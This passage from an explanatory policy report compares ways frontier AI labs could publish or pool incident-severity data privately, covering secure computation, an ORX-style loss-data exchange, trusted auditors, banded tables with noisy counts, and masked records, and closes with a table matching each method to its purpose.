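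The secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Reynolds and colleagues could not clean the data in the usual way because they never saw individual records. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that one firm formatted its data wrongly in the original project. It also describes the original version as a simple prototype that was limited to counts and sums and required people to enter data by hand on computers cut off from any network.

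Even when the inputs are encrypted, the published totals can reveal information about them. If three labs publish their combined number of severe incidents, any two of them can subtract their own counts to get the third's. In *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis, Magrefty showed that SCRAM's published totals could reveal sensitive information about single participants. Magrefty found existing privacy methods inadequate for such small groups and proposed two new ones. One turns whole numbers into yes-or-no answers and randomizes them, and the other publishes summaries of clusters of similar values. Frontier AI labs would face the same problem because there are only a handful of them. Noise that is just large enough to hide one incident in a pooled file is too small to hide a lab that contributed 400.

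#### The banks' loss-data exchange

Banks chose instead to trust a collector with their loss data: ORX, a nonprofit owned by its members. Operational risk professionals founded it in 2002 to exchange confidential loss data and develop common standards, according to ORX (2026). *ORX report rounds up loss events for members* recorded that after five years it had 36 member institutions and a database of 63,554 loss events worth €21.8 billion.

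ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) draws on 79 banks and a database of 1,292,110 events with €674 billion in losses. Total losses fell to a five-year low in 2025, but the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled, which the total alone would not show. ORX publishes a summary, but the full report is available only to members, subscribers and buyers.

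An exchange like this would give AI labs better benchmarks than any masked file, if they agreed on one severity scale. It would do less for the public, because the members decide what to release. The banks also took years to build their database, and there are far more banks than frontier labs.

### A trusted reader

A lab could let one outsider read the true file and publish the results. This outsider could be an auditor appointed under the White House accord of September 2026, an evaluator of AI models such as METR, or a confidential reporting body like the one NASA runs for aviation.

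An auditor can look for missing or wrongly scored incidents. The auditor can also ask why two similar failures received different ratings, which can't be done with any statistical method, and calculate the file's exact quantiles, with no error from masking or smoothing.

European financial supervisors already publish totals from confidential incident reports. Their first annual report covers 3,383 major incidents in 2025, about 282 a month, according to nocash.ro's *ESAs publish first Report on major ICT incidents under DORA* (2026). More than 60% occurred in the credit sector, about a third had cross-border effects, and 10% were related to cybersecurity. The supervisors could produce these figures because firms had to report incidents and use common definitions. A voluntary scheme such as SAFE would at first have neither mandatory reporting nor common definitions.

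Exact figures can still expose single records. Gillenwater and colleagues give the example of a company with two salaries, each paid to half of the staff. If the company hires one more person, the exact median reveals that person's salary. A trusted reader who published an exact median every month could likewise reveal how the lab scored a new incident. The trusted reader should therefore add noise to the published quantiles. At ε = 1, this reduces accuracy only slightly in a file of 400.

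The other danger is that someone else gets the file from the reader. In Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*, SCRAM's developers argue for encryption on the grounds that attackers could breach a trusted third party and steal its data. A second copy also gives a plaintiff's lawyers another place to look for the file. An auditor who works on the lab's premises and takes away only the results reduces both risks.

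### Banded tables

The simplest option is a table of how many incidents fall into each severity band. For the invented file, it would look roughly like this:

| Severity | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 157 |
| 10 to 25 | 128 |
| 25 to 50 | 82 |
| 50 to 100 | 30 |
| Over 100 | 3 |

The 200th incident lies in the second band and the 360th in the third. An outsider who assumes that scores are evenly spread within each band would estimate the median at 15.0 and the 90th percentile at 47.9. The true values are 13.9 and 46.1. These errors are smaller than those from a masked file with b = 10, and anyone can do the calculation by hand.

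Statistical offices commonly suppress small cells, such as those with fewer than five records. Hiding the 3 in the last row would not conceal it if the table also gave the total of 400, because readers could subtract the other rows. The lab would have to hide a second cell or merge the top two bands into "over 50", with 33 incidents. Readers would then lose all detail about the worst 8%.

Suppression becomes impractical when the lab divides the file further. With 20 combinations of model and quarter, each would average four incidents between 25 and 50 and fewer than two above 50. The lab would have to suppress most of the cells that outsiders care about. Publishing the table repeatedly can also reveal the severity of individual incidents. If the "over 50" band rises from 33 to 34 between two monthly editions and no other band changes, readers know that the new incident was severe.

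Noisy counts avoid both problems. With b = 2 in every cell, the table has ε = 1 and the lab doesn't need to suppress anything. The count of 30 would still be useful, but the count of 3 would have a standard error almost as large as the count. If the lab publishes a new table each month, it has to add up the privacy budgets.

### What masked records still offer

Central methods are more accurate, but publishing masked records lets outsiders investigate questions that nobody foresaw. They can test whether incidents form two groups, fit a new model of severe failures, or compare the records with those that another lab publishes later, all without using more of the privacy budget.

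For questions about severity alone, a noisy histogram offers much of the same freedom as masked records. With ten bands of 10 points each and ε = 1, the number of incidents above 50 has a standard error of about 6. The masked file with b = 10 gives similar accuracy but has a privacy budget of ε = 10. Masked records have a clearer advantage when each row contains other information, such as the model, the quarter and a masked financial loss, because a histogram covering every combination would have too many nearly empty cells. But publishing more columns makes each incident easier to identify, as the previous section explained.

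The second advantage is that no one has to hold a file of the true scores. Customers or labs could mask each score before sending it to a shared collector, which would have no true scores to lose or hand over to a court. An individual lab could also mask scores as it logged incidents and keep no originals, but then it could not correct its ratings and auditors could not check them. Most labs need their true scores to decide which failures to fix first, so this advantage matters mainly for pooled data.

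### Matching the method to the purpose

The table assumes a budget of about ε = 1 for the central methods. The record counts are rough guides for independent records.

| Purpose | Records needed | Who must be trusted | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of incidents above a fixed severity | Any number, if the count is well above 1.4 | The lab | Laplace noise on the count |
| One to four quantiles chosen in advance, up to about the 90th percentile | A few hundred | The lab, or an auditor who checks the calculation | Exponential mechanism or JointExp |
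| The maximum or the 99th percentile | Several thousand | The lab | Unbounded algorithm, or noisy counts above high thresholds |
| A simple overview for the public | A few hundred, with few subgroups | The lab | Banded table with noisy counts |
| A check for missing or wrongly scored incidents | Any number | The auditor | Trusted reader |
| Industry quantiles, with a shared collector | Several thousand from many labs | The collector | Loss-data exchange like ORX |
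| Industry quantiles, without a shared collector | Several thousand from many labs | Two servers not to collude | Secure computation |
| Quantiles of scores that each holder keeps private | Tens of thousands | No one with the true scores | Local protocol |
| Questions nobody foresaw, including links between severity and other columns | A few hundred with mild noise (b = 10), thousands with b = 22 | The lab to follow its disclosed masking rule | Masked records |
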